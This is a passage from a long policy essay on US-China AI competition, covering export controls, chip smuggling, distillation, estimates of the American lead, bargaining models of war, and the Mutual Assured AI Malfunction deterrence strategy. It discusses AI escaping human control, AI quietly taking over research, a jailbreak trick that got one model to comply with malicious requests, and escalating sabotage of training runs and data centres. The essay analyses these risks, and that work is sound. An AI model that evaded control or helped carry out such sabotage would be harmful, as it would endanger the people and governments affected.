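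In Aschenbrenner's plan, China gets an offer once it has fallen hopelessly behind, whereas in O'Keefe's, the case for admitting China gets stronger as it catches up. The nuclear agreements that included the Soviet Union fit O'Keefe's expectation better, because they came after the American monopoly had ended.

The easier terms would also do less to limit repression. China could regulate dangerous models strictly and still use software to choose people for internment in Xinjiang, and neither O'Keefe's safety rules nor a promise of non-interference would stop it. Amodei's plan does aim to limit repression, which is a major reason the Chinese government would resist it. Anyone drafting a real offer would have to choose between bargaining over how China builds AI and bargaining over how it treats its citizens, because China could easily reject an offer that demanded changes to both.

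O'Keefe's and Aschenbrenner's plans are also hard to combine. O'Keefe thinks his plan would work best if private companies did most of the development, since governments regulate companies more readily than their own military programmes. If the American government ran a secret superintelligence project, it would be asking other members to open their labs to inspectors while it had the strongest reasons to keep its own closed.

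None of the three explains in much detail how the leaders would later give up or share their power. Forethought, a research group, takes up this problem in a later note, *AGI and World Government*, which considers the possibility that the first project to build human-level AI becomes a de facto world government. The note favours a coalition of democratic governments over a single country. Governing arrangements would be explicitly interim, and countries outside the coalition would receive major benefits and credible reassurance. An interim arrangement is close to the opposite of an eternal 1991, and a rival has more reason to accept a temporary disadvantage than a permanent one, provided it believes the arrangement will end.

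### Tegmark's objection

All these plans assume that the leader can control what it builds. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark attacked that assumption in *The Hopium Wars*, published in the same month as Amodei's essay. He calls the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either one builds it, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. He reasons that developers will build AGI before anyone knows how to control it.

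A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Let *p* be the chance that whoever builds AGI first loses control of it, with the same disaster whichever side that is. Let *V* be the value of a world where democracies win and keep control, and *A* the value of one where an authoritarian state does. The expected benefit of democracies getting there first is then:

(1 − *p*) × (*V* − *A*)

When *p*, the chance that AI destroys humanity, is small, the lead is worth nearly the whole difference between the two worlds, but at 0.95 it is worth only a twentieth of that. According to Corr, Amodei put the chance at 10% to 25% in 2023. Even the higher figure would leave three-quarters of the value of winning, so he and Tegmark can agree about the danger of dictatorship and still reach opposite conclusions. But the formula only compares one winner with another, and a 25% chance of catastrophe could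 still be a terrible risk to take if both sides were able to hold off.

Tegmark gave several reasons for thinking *p* is high. Most work on making models safe trained them not to say bad things, and he doubted that this changed what they aimed for. He also expected the first AGI to combine language models with memory, databases and other software, and he thought research on controlling such hybrids had barely begun. AI companies spent far less on control than on capability. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI. These reasons justify serious worry, but they don't establish a probability, and the lack of a solution so far doesn't show that nobody will find one in time.

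Tegmark also thinks the entente would make the danger worse. If the West scales quickly to win, he argues, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will cut corners. He wants each country to allow "tool AI", which he defines as controllable AI that helps people with specific goals, and to hold back AGI until its makers can give numerical safety guarantees. Regulators already ask for such guarantees in other industries, and he gives the example of jet engines, whose failure rate is below 0.0001% per hour. The United States and China would each adopt such standards out of self-interest, as they did for medicines and aircraft, then harmonise them and press other countries to follow.

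The first stage of this plan has the advantage of needing no treaty, but it requires both governments to believe that AGI would be uncontrollable. A government that thought *p* was 10% could see its rival's caution as a chance to win, and Aschenbrenner's worry about secret crash programmes would fully apply. If tool AI means AI that people can control, regulators also need a reliable way to tell which systems qualify.

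### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Aschenbrenner had already given the main answer to Tegmark. He agrees that nobody knows how to control superintelligence reliably, and that is one of his reasons for wanting a lead. He argues that a country two years ahead can use part of its lead to delay a training run or move much of its computing power to safety research, which a country in a close race can't do. On this view, *p* falls as the lead grows.

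How good this answer is depends partly on how long the control problem would take to solve. Aschenbrenner's examples are delays of three or six months, while Tegmark says waiting another couple of decades would be worth it. A two-year lead could leave enough time for six months of extra work, but it would run out long before twenty years of work was finished. Tegmark later described a growing split among people who work on AI safety, with one camp arguing that superintelligence is inevitable and that its own side should therefore build it safely first.

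The leader also has to know how far ahead it is. American officials got this badly wrong in the 1940s, when the Soviet bomb came sooner than they expected. A president who believed the lead was two years might approve a six-month pause and find that a rival had stolen the model in the meantime. Suspicion of such a theft could also keep a president from ever approving a pause.

Even a real lead over China would leave American companies under pressure from one another. If OpenAI were two years ahead of every Chinese developer but only two months ahead of Google, its managers would still worry about stopping for six months. This is part of Aschenbrenner's case for merging the labs under one command. O'Keefe's common safety rules would address the problem by binding every developer in the member states, but Aschenbrenner thinks regulators would be too slow in a year when the situation changed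 every week. Amodei, who runs one of the companies that would have to stop, calls for "close cooperation" between companies and governments but doesn't say who could order a pause.

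## January 2025 to August 2026: the size of the lead and the plan for a coalition

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering, and published its weights for anyone to use. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, previewed four months earlier, on tests of mathematics and programming. A week later Nvidia's market value fell by almost $600 billion in a day. American chip controls had been in force for more than two years, so R1 became the main evidence in the argument over whether the controls could keep China behind.

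### Two readings of DeepSeek

Amodei published an essay on 29 January arguing that R1 strengthened the case for controls. He estimated that better methods cut the cost of training a model of a given ability about fourfold each year, so repeating an earlier result should cost much less. DeepSeek had come close to "U.S. models 7-10 months older", as quoted in Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*. If costs fall fourfold each year, a delay of that length would by itself cut them by more than half. DeepSeek's cost figure of $5.58 million also left out research and experiments, and Bank of America analysts called it misleading for that reason, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

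Amodei thought R1 was possible because developers had only just learned to train models to reason. The first gains were cheap, so several companies could make them at once, a temporary situation he called a "crossover point". He expected further gains to take far more computing power, eventually millions of chips, and thought China could get that many only if the United States let it.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published the same day, drew the opposite lesson. It argued that the controls might be accelerating China's progress, because shortages push Chinese engineers to use chips more efficiently, while American companies lose sales.

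DeepSeek's engineering gives this some support. The company trained V3, the model underneath R1, on Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market with slower connections, and wrote software to work around them. But the H800 was legal to sell until October 2023, so V3 provides little evidence about the stricter rules that followed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. And DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies with many more chips could use them too.

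Amodei expected the crossover to end quickly, but more than a year later Chinese developers were still only months behind. Anthropic attributes the small gap to smuggling, rented chips and distillation, and credits the controls for China being behind at all. Both claims can be true, but together they could explain a gap of almost any size. A better test would be to close the loopholes and see whether the gap grows. By May 2026 American prosecutors were pursuing smugglers and the White House had published a memo on distillation, but the government did not restrict rented chips until November.

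### Selling chips to China

The Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 and turned to promoting exports. In July, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to help groups of American companies sell complete packages of chips, data centres, models and applications abroad. Anthropic supported the plan, but its head of national security told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should not fill China's data centres around the world with American chips (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*).

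Policy on chip sales to China changed several times. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a weakened chip Nvidia had designed to fit the 2023 limits. In July the administration agreed to grant licences, but at the end of the month Chinese regulators called Nvidia in to explain alleged security flaws in the H20. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the American government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips to China, while Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20.

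On 2 December 2025 Chhabra urged senators to resist sales of anything close to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, including the H200. Six days later Trump said he would allow the H200. It performs almost seven times as many operations per second as the H20, and over three times the level at which the 2023 rule applied its strictest controls. The formal rule followed in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists its main conditions:

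- Sales to China and Macau could not exceed half the number of chips sold to American customers for use at home.
- Exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American buyers.
- Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers.
- A third party had to test the chips in the United States, where they also incurred a 25% tariff on the way through.

The conditions protected American supply and raised money. None of them required the Chinese government to accept a rule about AI, so this offer of access did not test the bargain Amodei and Aschenbrenner proposed.

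China hardly took up the offer at first. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). American reluctance does not seem to have been the cause, since The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

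Beijing was the larger obstacle, because it wanted companies to buy Chinese processors. It allowed the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company had American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and around 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong.

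Those 600,000 chips have nearly as much processing power as all the chips smuggled into China through 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. If Beijing let them in, China's stock of compute would grow by more than a quarter. So for most of 2026, China's import policy did as much as American law to keep these chips out, and the Chinese government could change that policy in a day.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that sales would make China dependent on American technology. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* answers that the smuggling shows China already depends on American chips, yet it still spends heavily on making its own. Anthropic makes a similar point by quoting a Chinese cloud executive who dismissed the idea that imports would slow the drive for self-sufficiency. If China will continue that drive whatever Washington does,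 selling it chips gives it more compute now without delaying its own chip industry.

### Smuggling, rented chips and distillation

Reselling a chip through a third country is the simplest way round the controls. Anthropic cites government and press reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips. In October 2026 the *New York Times* reported on Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer already accused of supplying restricted chips to China. American intelligence officials believed that one of its former executives, who was close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Beijing has denied trying to spy on Huang. Huang resigned on 12 November, but Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

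The scandal changed policy faster than two years of argument about compute had. In mid-November BIS issued a rule on renting chips to Chinese companies through data centres abroad. The agency seems to have been reluctant, since it announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026).

The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, or in other countries under American arms embargoes, more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit works out as:

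12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The limit is less than 1% of the 100,000 H100s that xAI installed at Memphis in 2024. Linked data centres count as one, so a Chinese company cannot stay under the limit by splitting a training run between connected sites. A data centre that already sells more than the limit to such customers has 90 days from 19 November, or until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Systems that only recommend products or videos are exempt if the supplier reports them.

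Chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence for any use, unless the recipient is an American company and the supplier files monthly reports. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and threatened countermeasures, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

The rule may not survive a court challenge. BIS had previously told companies that its regulations did not cover providing computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It had also asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it authority over such services. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the act has not passed and questions whether BIS has the power to impose the whole rule without it.

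Distillation is harder to stop. A developer can train its model on a rival model's answers or use the rival model to grade its own model's work. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed only about 150,000 of these exchanges to DeepSeek. Only Anthropic has the records, and the number of exchanges does not show how much they improved the Chinese models.

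Distillation helps a follower approach the model it copies but doesn't easily take the follower past it, and nobody outside a company can distil a model that the company keeps to itself. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected partners access to its Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software flaws on its own. Restricting releases in this way would protect a lead better than banning fraudulent accounts, but the leader would have to give up customers.

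### Where the measures stood in December 2026

Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to add three bills on chips to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century, so all three were likely to become law, but none had yet.

| Measure | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
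|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | Set national limits on chip imports | Formally rescinded in November, 18 months after enforcement stopped |
| H200 licences | Allow sales to approved Chinese buyers case by case | Still available, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Rule on remote access | Requires licences for large rentals to Chinese companies | In force since 19 November; open for comment until 19 January 2027 |
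| Remote Access Security Act | Would give BIS clear authority over rented computing | Passed by the House in January, not law |
| AI Overwatch Act | Would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and limit remote access | Agreed for the defence bill, not law |
| Chip Security Act | Would require exported chips to have location tracking or a similar safeguard | Agreed for the defence bill, not law |
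| Match Act | Would tighten limits on chipmaking machines | Agreed for the defence bill, not law |

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips in the three months to late October. Its interim chief executive announced the end of shipments on 17 November without giving a reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Eastland describes the ban in the AI Overwatch Act as starting one generation above the H200, so Nvidia could resume these sales even if the act passed.

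The Match Act requires the administration to negotiate with allies first, then apply American controls to their companies even if the allies do not agree. An earlier version would have stopped firms such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China. The latest version allows servicing with American permission, which weakens the control on the technology China has found hardest to replace.

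In a November interview reported in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump suggested that the United States could sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they would no longer be the most advanced. This would keep China a fixed distance behind, while Anthropic wants the distance to grow. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will probably want tighter controls than Trump does. A Chinese company planning a data centre for 2029 can't know which American chips it will be able to buy, which gives it a reason to invest in Chinese ones.

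### The two scenarios for 2028

*2028*, which Anthropic published in May 2026 while Washington was still licensing H200 sales, describes two futures. In the first, the United States and its allies have closed the loopholes, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, with the lead growing. When an American company makes a breakthrough in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls, and Chinese models are a few months behind. Chinese companies sell cheap, adequate AI across poorer countries and run it on older chips, which they can spare because American chips serve their home market.

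Anthropic estimated that the lead was "at least several months" at the time of writing, so its goal was to at least double it in about two years. It expected most of the gain to come from compute, with a lead in chips compounding into a lead in everything else. Its reasoning was that companies with more chips can run more experiments and find better methods, and that as AI takes over more of the research, extra chips speed up that research too.

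Anthropic took its main figures from others. The estimate that Huawei would produce 4% of Nvidia's total processing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027 comes from Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who had worked on chip controls in the Biden White House. He compared the two companies' published plans. Epoch AI later estimated less than 4% for 2026. Anthropic also cites a study that found the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened the controls. The ratio is now about 7 to 1, by Epoch AI's count of where chips have ended up since 2022.

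Chhabra had described a larger American lead to the Senate five months earlier. He said that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that American companies produced about a hundred times as many chips as China ("two orders of magnitude"). If both figures were right, China would be producing well under 1% as much computing power as American companies. He counted chips from every American designer, while McGuire counted only Nvidia's, but that can't explain the whole difference. McGuire's figure is safer to use, and it still puts China far behind.

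The compute figures measure chips, while Anthropic's target is in months. A rough calculation connects them. Suppose both countries know the same methods and China trains its best models with *R* times less compute. If the best models' effective compute (the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) grows *g*-fold each year, China will reach today's American level after *L* years, where:

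*R* = *g*^*L*

Epoch AI has estimated that developers increase the compute they spend on training by four to five times a year. Taking four, and Amodei's fourfold annual gain from better methods, *g* is 16. The results are:

| Compute ratio | Lead |
|---|---|
| 7 to 1 (Epoch AI's current count) | 8 months |
| 11 to 1 (Anthropic's cited study) | 10 months |
| 16 to 1 | 12 months |
| 256 to 1 | 24 months |

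The calculation is crude, because a country doesn't use all its compute on its best model, and China could concentrate its chips on one project. It also assumes that China knows the same methods, so secrecy would lengthen the lead. Distillation would shorten it. Still, the calculation suggests that tighter chip controls could plausibly bring a lead of about a year, but that a two-year lead would need something more, such as American companies keeping their methods and best models secret, or AI speeding up AI research as Anthropic expects.

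Anthropic also thinks a Chinese lead would be less safe. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. In one American government test, DeepSeek's model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. These figures describe Chinese companies that were behind and short of chips, and don't show whether those companies would be more or less careful if they were further behind.

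Anthropic describes how a lead would produce the favourable terms it wants. A stronger America would attract more partners, whose support would make it stronger still, until Beijing had reason to cooperate on AI governance and trade. Anthropic doesn't say what those terms would be, or why a government it describes as determined to catch up would agree to them.

### How many months

Three independent bodies have published estimates of the gap that Anthropic wants to widen. They measure different things but get similar answers.

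Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into one score for each model. It then measures how long a Chinese model takes to match the score of the best American one. In January 2026 it reported an average delay of seven months since 2023, with a low of four and a high of fourteen. This is the best measure of the trend, but it has the same faults as the benchmarks. Developers can train models to do well on published questions, and a developer that is behind and wants to prove itself has good reason to do so.

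The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) partly avoids this problem by running the models itself and including unpublished questions. In spring 2026 it tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and judged it about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI isn't neutral, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, but its result is close to Epoch AI's.

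In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, drawing on outside data, estimated that the best open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. This is only a rough comparison of countries, because some of the strongest open-weight models are American, though most are Chinese, and the estimate leaves out any Chinese model whose developer keeps it private. It is more useful for judging when an ability that only a few companies control will become available to everyone.

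A lead of seven or eight months is shorter than the one-year minimum that Anthropic wants. The six-month pause for safety that Aschenbrenner proposed would use up most of that lead. The estimates also do not clearly show that the gap has widened since the controls began, though it might have closed without them.

All three estimates compare models that outsiders can test. The real gap could be larger if American companies are holding back their most capable models, or smaller if Chinese companies are. The estimates also don't measure how many copies of a model each side can run. Amodei imagines a data centre running the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million assigned to military strategy, 10 million to designing weapons and so on. A rival with an equally good model and a seventh of the chips could run only about 14 million. On this view, the gap in compute matters more than the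 gap in months, and it is also much larger.

None of these figures measures military strength. Anthropic claims that a government could start using a new ability, such as better control of drone swarms, within weeks. It cites Chinese military purchases of DeepSeek models for that kind of work, but the purchases don't show that the models work in battle. Soldiers also need drones, secure networks and training. Chhabra himself told the Senate that China's manufacturing and defence industries were more than twice the size of America's and that its shipbuilding capacity was over 200 times as large. China also added more than ten times as much electricity capacity as the United States in 2024. A country with slightly worse models and far more factories could get more military use out of AI than the country with the best models.

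### The coalition plan of June 2026

Amodei returned to his idea of a coalition in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by then more certain of the stakes. He compares a war between a country with powerful AI and one three years behind to Second World War marines fighting medieval swordsmen. The most optimistic lead in *2028* is two years, a year shorter than the one in his comparison.

Under the plan, democracies would first form the coalition, then share chips and chipmaking machines freely among themselves while denying them to adversaries. Amodei calls the Match and AI Overwatch bills a good first step and wants allied governments to pass similar laws. Members would use AI to defend one another and would protect one another against threats from AI, including by making enough drones and cyberdefences and sharing intelligence. They would also spread AI's benefits faster within the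 coalition, for example by approving new medicines under common standards, and help each other if AI destroyed jobs.

Members would also coordinate their safety rules. For the United States, Amodei proposes independent tests of the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. Shared rules like these would address a weakness of his 2024 essay by reducing the pressure on companies in member states to outrun one another.

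The conditions on repression are the largest change. In 2024 he wanted countries to support the promotion of democracy in exchange for AI's benefits. Now members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home, similar to those he recommends for the United States:

- Courts or another legitimate authority could stop fully autonomous weapons from carrying out unlawful orders.
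- Governments could not use such weapons against their own citizens.
- Police and intelligence agencies could not get round privacy law by buying personal data in bulk from companies.
- Anyone facing action by the government would have access to AI as capable as the government's own.

A monarchy could in principle meet these conditions without holding an election. Amodei wants to start with like-minded democracies and gradually admit countries that are "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet the standards, ideally until the whole world has joined. This brings him closer to the open-club order. But he doesn't say who would write the standards or check compliance, or whether a country that met them would have a right to join. He also wants to make clear what countries would lose by staying outside, and to use the coalition to "contain and outcompete" regimes that remain committed to repression.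 The Chinese government would have to decide whether the plan was offering it membership or trying to defeat it.

Checking compliance would be harder than it is for chips. Inspectors can count processors, but they would need to see a police force's records to find out whether it uses AI to pick out dissidents. Amodei also promises that each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, which is hard to reconcile with outsiders judging how it treats its citizens.

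Anthropic would gain from much of this, because a coalition that shares AI freely would hold back its Chinese competitors and be a large market for an American developer. Chhabra also asked the government to buy from all the leading American AI companies, including his own. However, Anthropic lost customers in September 2025 when it stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese entities anywhere in the world, and its proposed safety tests would apply to its own models. Nvidia has had an equally direct interest in the opposite policy.

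The United States would not yet qualify for membership on Amodei's terms. As he points out, American law still allows agencies to buy and analyse in bulk the data that citizens share with private companies. The US government has also agreed to supply advanced chips to Gulf monarchies without asking for safeguards like his. Before applying the conditions to newcomers, the founding members would have to pass laws limiting their own police, armies and intelligence services, just as AI was making those services more powerful.

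## 2025 and 2026: whether a lead can be turned into an agreement without provoking conflict

Amodei expects isolated adversaries to accept the coalition's offer eventually, because they will have no better option. That may be true of China once the coalition is far ahead. But China also has to decide what to do before then, while it can still slow the coalition down. At that stage, it has only a promise of later benefits from a coalition that would no longer need its cooperation.

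### Why governments miss bargains that suit both

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that could foresee how a war would end would both gain by settling on similar terms instead. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) showed that such a settlement exists under very broad conditions, and asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach it.

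One reason is that each government knows its own strength and determination better than its rival does, and can gain by exaggerating or hiding them. AI adds to this problem because a government can't easily tell from afar which algorithms a rival is running, as the essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out.

The commitment problem can cause a war even when neither side has any secrets. A rising country promises to treat its rival well, but once it is stronger it can demand more, and no court can stop it. The rival foresees this and may fight while it still has a chance. According to Fearon, the declining country attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing army. Russia could have promised not to exploit its strength in the Balkans, but Fearon calls such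 a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". He thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk a war, but didn't cause the war by itself.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that bargains break down when power shifts by a large amount in a short time. If the amount the rising state can secure by force will increase in the next period by more than both sides together save by not fighting, that state cannot credibly promise enough to keep the peace.

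### A worked example

Suppose country A is building a lead in AI and country B is behind. Once A's lead matures, they will divide a prize worth 100, which stands for the wealth and influence that advanced AI brings. B can start a conflict before then, using anything from sabotage to war, with a 40% chance of winning the whole prize. If B waits until the lead has matured, its chance of winning falls to 10%. Each side loses 15 in a conflict, whether or not it wins. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for the United States and China.

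If B acts now, the expected results are:

B: 0.40 × 100 − 15 = 25

A: 0.60 × 100 − 15 = 45

Any later division that gives B between 25 and 55 therefore suits both, since A keeps at least 45. A would happily promise B 40. But if B started a conflict after the lead had matured, it would expect to lose by it:

B: 0.10 × 100 − 15 = −5

B then has no credible threat, so A doesn't have to offer it anything. Because B can foresee this, it may decide to act now, which is worth 25 to it, rather than wait and get nothing, even though the conflict would waste 30 that the two could have shared.

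Even if A were more generous than this, or B were a very good negotiator, A would never need to leave B more than 25, because A could get 75 by force once its lead had matured. That is no better than what B can get by acting now. The example is exactly on the borderline of Powell's test, because what A can secure by force rises by 30, from 45 to 75, and avoiding conflict also saves 30. A slightly faster shift would favour conflict however well the two negotiated.

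The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Case | B's gain from acting now | What A has to offer B later | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 25 | 0 | May act |
| Conflict costs B 40 | 0 | 0 | Waits |
| B's later chance is 30% | 25 | 15 | May act |
| Conflict costs each side 5 | 35 | 5 | May act |

If B would lose 40 or more in a conflict, it gains nothing by acting and waits. It would almost certainly lose that much in a war between nuclear powers. It might lose less by launching a cyberattack on a data centre, so the commitment problem is more likely to lead to sabotage than to invasion.

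B's chance after the lead matures is the hardest to estimate, because it depends on whether nuclear weapons would still protect the weaker side. The AI policy researcher Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), doubts that even a superintelligence could disable every weapon, and thinks dozens of warheads might survive. B would then still pose a serious threat however far ahead A got. Pruet and colleagues describe how this could change. Missile submarines deter an attack only because they are so hard to find, and if AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, navies would gain a century's progress by 2040.

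### Making a later promise credible

A could pay B in instalments as A's lead grows. Suppose B's chance of winning a conflict falls in three stages, from 40% to 30%, 20% and then 10%, so that the value of acting falls from 25 to 15, 5 and then nothing. If A pays B 10, 10 and 5 from its own funds as these stages pass, B never gains by acting. A ends up with 75, well above the 45 it would have after a conflict. If A stops paying after the first stage, B can still act. With smaller stages, each side needs to trust the other less. Powell discusses a similar model in which one state gives way to another in many small steps without fighting, though a big enough jump in power can still lead to conflict.

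A also has to choose what to offer. Chips are a convincing offer because A has little control over them once it has sold them. Rented computing is worth less to a rival that fears being cut off. A lead-first coalition would have to decide whether keeping its leverage mattered more than being believed.

Instalments would not help much if AI began to do most AI research itself and the lead grew enormously within months. People who expect a lead to be decisive often expect such sudden growth. Aschenbrenner's plan has the worst timing, because he would make China an offer only when the United States was clearly going to win. By then China would have the least reason to believe the offer and would already have had years to act.

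*Shared control of supply.* A could let B keep enough chips and factories to remain dangerous. If B's later chance were 30%, B could secure 15 through its own threat, and only the other 10 would depend on A keeping its promise. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory used to let their rivals gain some too, so that the rivals had less reason to attack. American chip controls do the opposite. But the more A shares, the smaller the lead it hoped to bargain with. The Baruch Plan would have gone further by putting all dangerous plants under an international body.

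Verification would let B check whether A was keeping its word, but B would still need a way to respond if A broke it. Openness can also backfire, because a government that learns how far behind it is may become more willing to act.

*Outside guarantors.* A third party strong enough to punish A for breaking a treaty would solve the problem, but no country could do so if A had a decisive military advantage. The essay on competition and war gives a country alone with superintelligence a more than 50% chance of gaining such an advantage. The best candidates for guarantor are the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which supply the chip industry and could threaten to withhold machines and memory from an American government that broke its promises. But they would have to defy the United States, which protects them, and the Match Act would let Washington apply its controls to their companies without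 their consent.

The leader might also build the promise into the AI. Delaney suggests that the United States could train its systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block anyone from building a replacement without that safeguard. He doubts that the United States would restrict itself this way. China would also need to inspect the model and be sure that no unrestricted copy existed, which would be very hard to prove.

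### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, accept that a country falling behind would act early, and propose a stable peace based on that threat. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and founded a drone company, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplied data to AI developers and the American military. The strategy recommends making more drones and using more AI in the armed forces, so Schmidt and Wang had business interests in some of its recommendations.

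They argue that a bid for superintelligence endangers every other state whether it goes wrong or right. If the builder loses control of its AI, everyone may die, and if it keeps control, it can dictate to the rest. Other major powers would therefore disable the project before it was finished, and a government that expected this would not make the bid. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They say they are describing a situation that already exists, not calling for attacks. A rival could respond in increasingly severe steps:

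1. It spies on the developer's messages, staff devices and buildings.
2. It secretly damages a training run or makes chips fail more often.
3. It openly attacks data centres, or the power plants that supply them, with cyberweapons.
4. It attacks the same targets physically.
5. It widens the conflict and threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that each government make clear in advance what would lead it to take each step. Under their plan, companies would build large data centres far from cities, and governments would agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They also propose inspections, some by AI systems that would report only whether a site complied, and switches that would let several states shut down a project together. They hope the stalemate will lead to a détente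 in which states slowly develop superintelligence under joint supervision and negotiate how to share its benefits.

This directly challenges Aschenbrenner's government project. Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to detect such a project by satellite and try to stop it instead of waiting for American terms. But they also want the United States to make more chips at home and compete hard, so they object to a bid for dominance rather than to a modest lead. In the worked example, the threat they describe keeps A's lead from fully developing, so the two sides have to bargain while B still has a good chance.

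### Criticisms of the sabotage strategy

AI improves gradually, whereas a nuclear strike is unmistakable. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that the strategy's red lines are unclear and that rivals could not monitor them. Delaney adds that a government could enlarge its training runs in small steps, leaving a rival no obvious moment to intervene. In reply, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) proposes one red line, a large fleet of AIs developing the next generation without human help. It also argues that vague threats can work. The United States has never defined exactly which cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down its power grid. But everyone would notice a nationwide blackout, while AI could gradually take over a company's research without any outsider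 knowing.

Jason Ross Arnold's main point in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, is that governments may misjudge a rival's AI project. If spies underestimate the project, their government acts too late, and if they overestimate it, their government may attack for no reason. David Abecassis, another critic, warned that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, and that weak security at AI companies makes spying easy. But those companies have commercial reasons to improve their security, and deterrence would lose this advantage if they did.

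*Escalation.* Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and warned of attacks based on bad intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race for superintelligence creates these dangers with or without their strategy, and that agreed steps would make them easier to manage. They are right that the race creates the dangers, but under their strategy governments would also develop more ways to attack data centres. A president who discovered Chinese code in an American power plant might not know whether it was meant for an AI project or for a war over Taiwan.

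Rehman and colleagues also argued that the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone, because a government loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival sabotages it, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would still slow the project, and that protecting it would take money and time.

Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a victim may not know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja say this doesn't matter, because sabotage can stop a project even if nobody identifies the saboteur. But they also want early attacks to warn the rival that it has crossed a line. The rival won't get that warning if its engineers blame a failed training run on faulty chips. Sabotage meant as a warning has to be open, and open attacks are more likely to bring retaliation.

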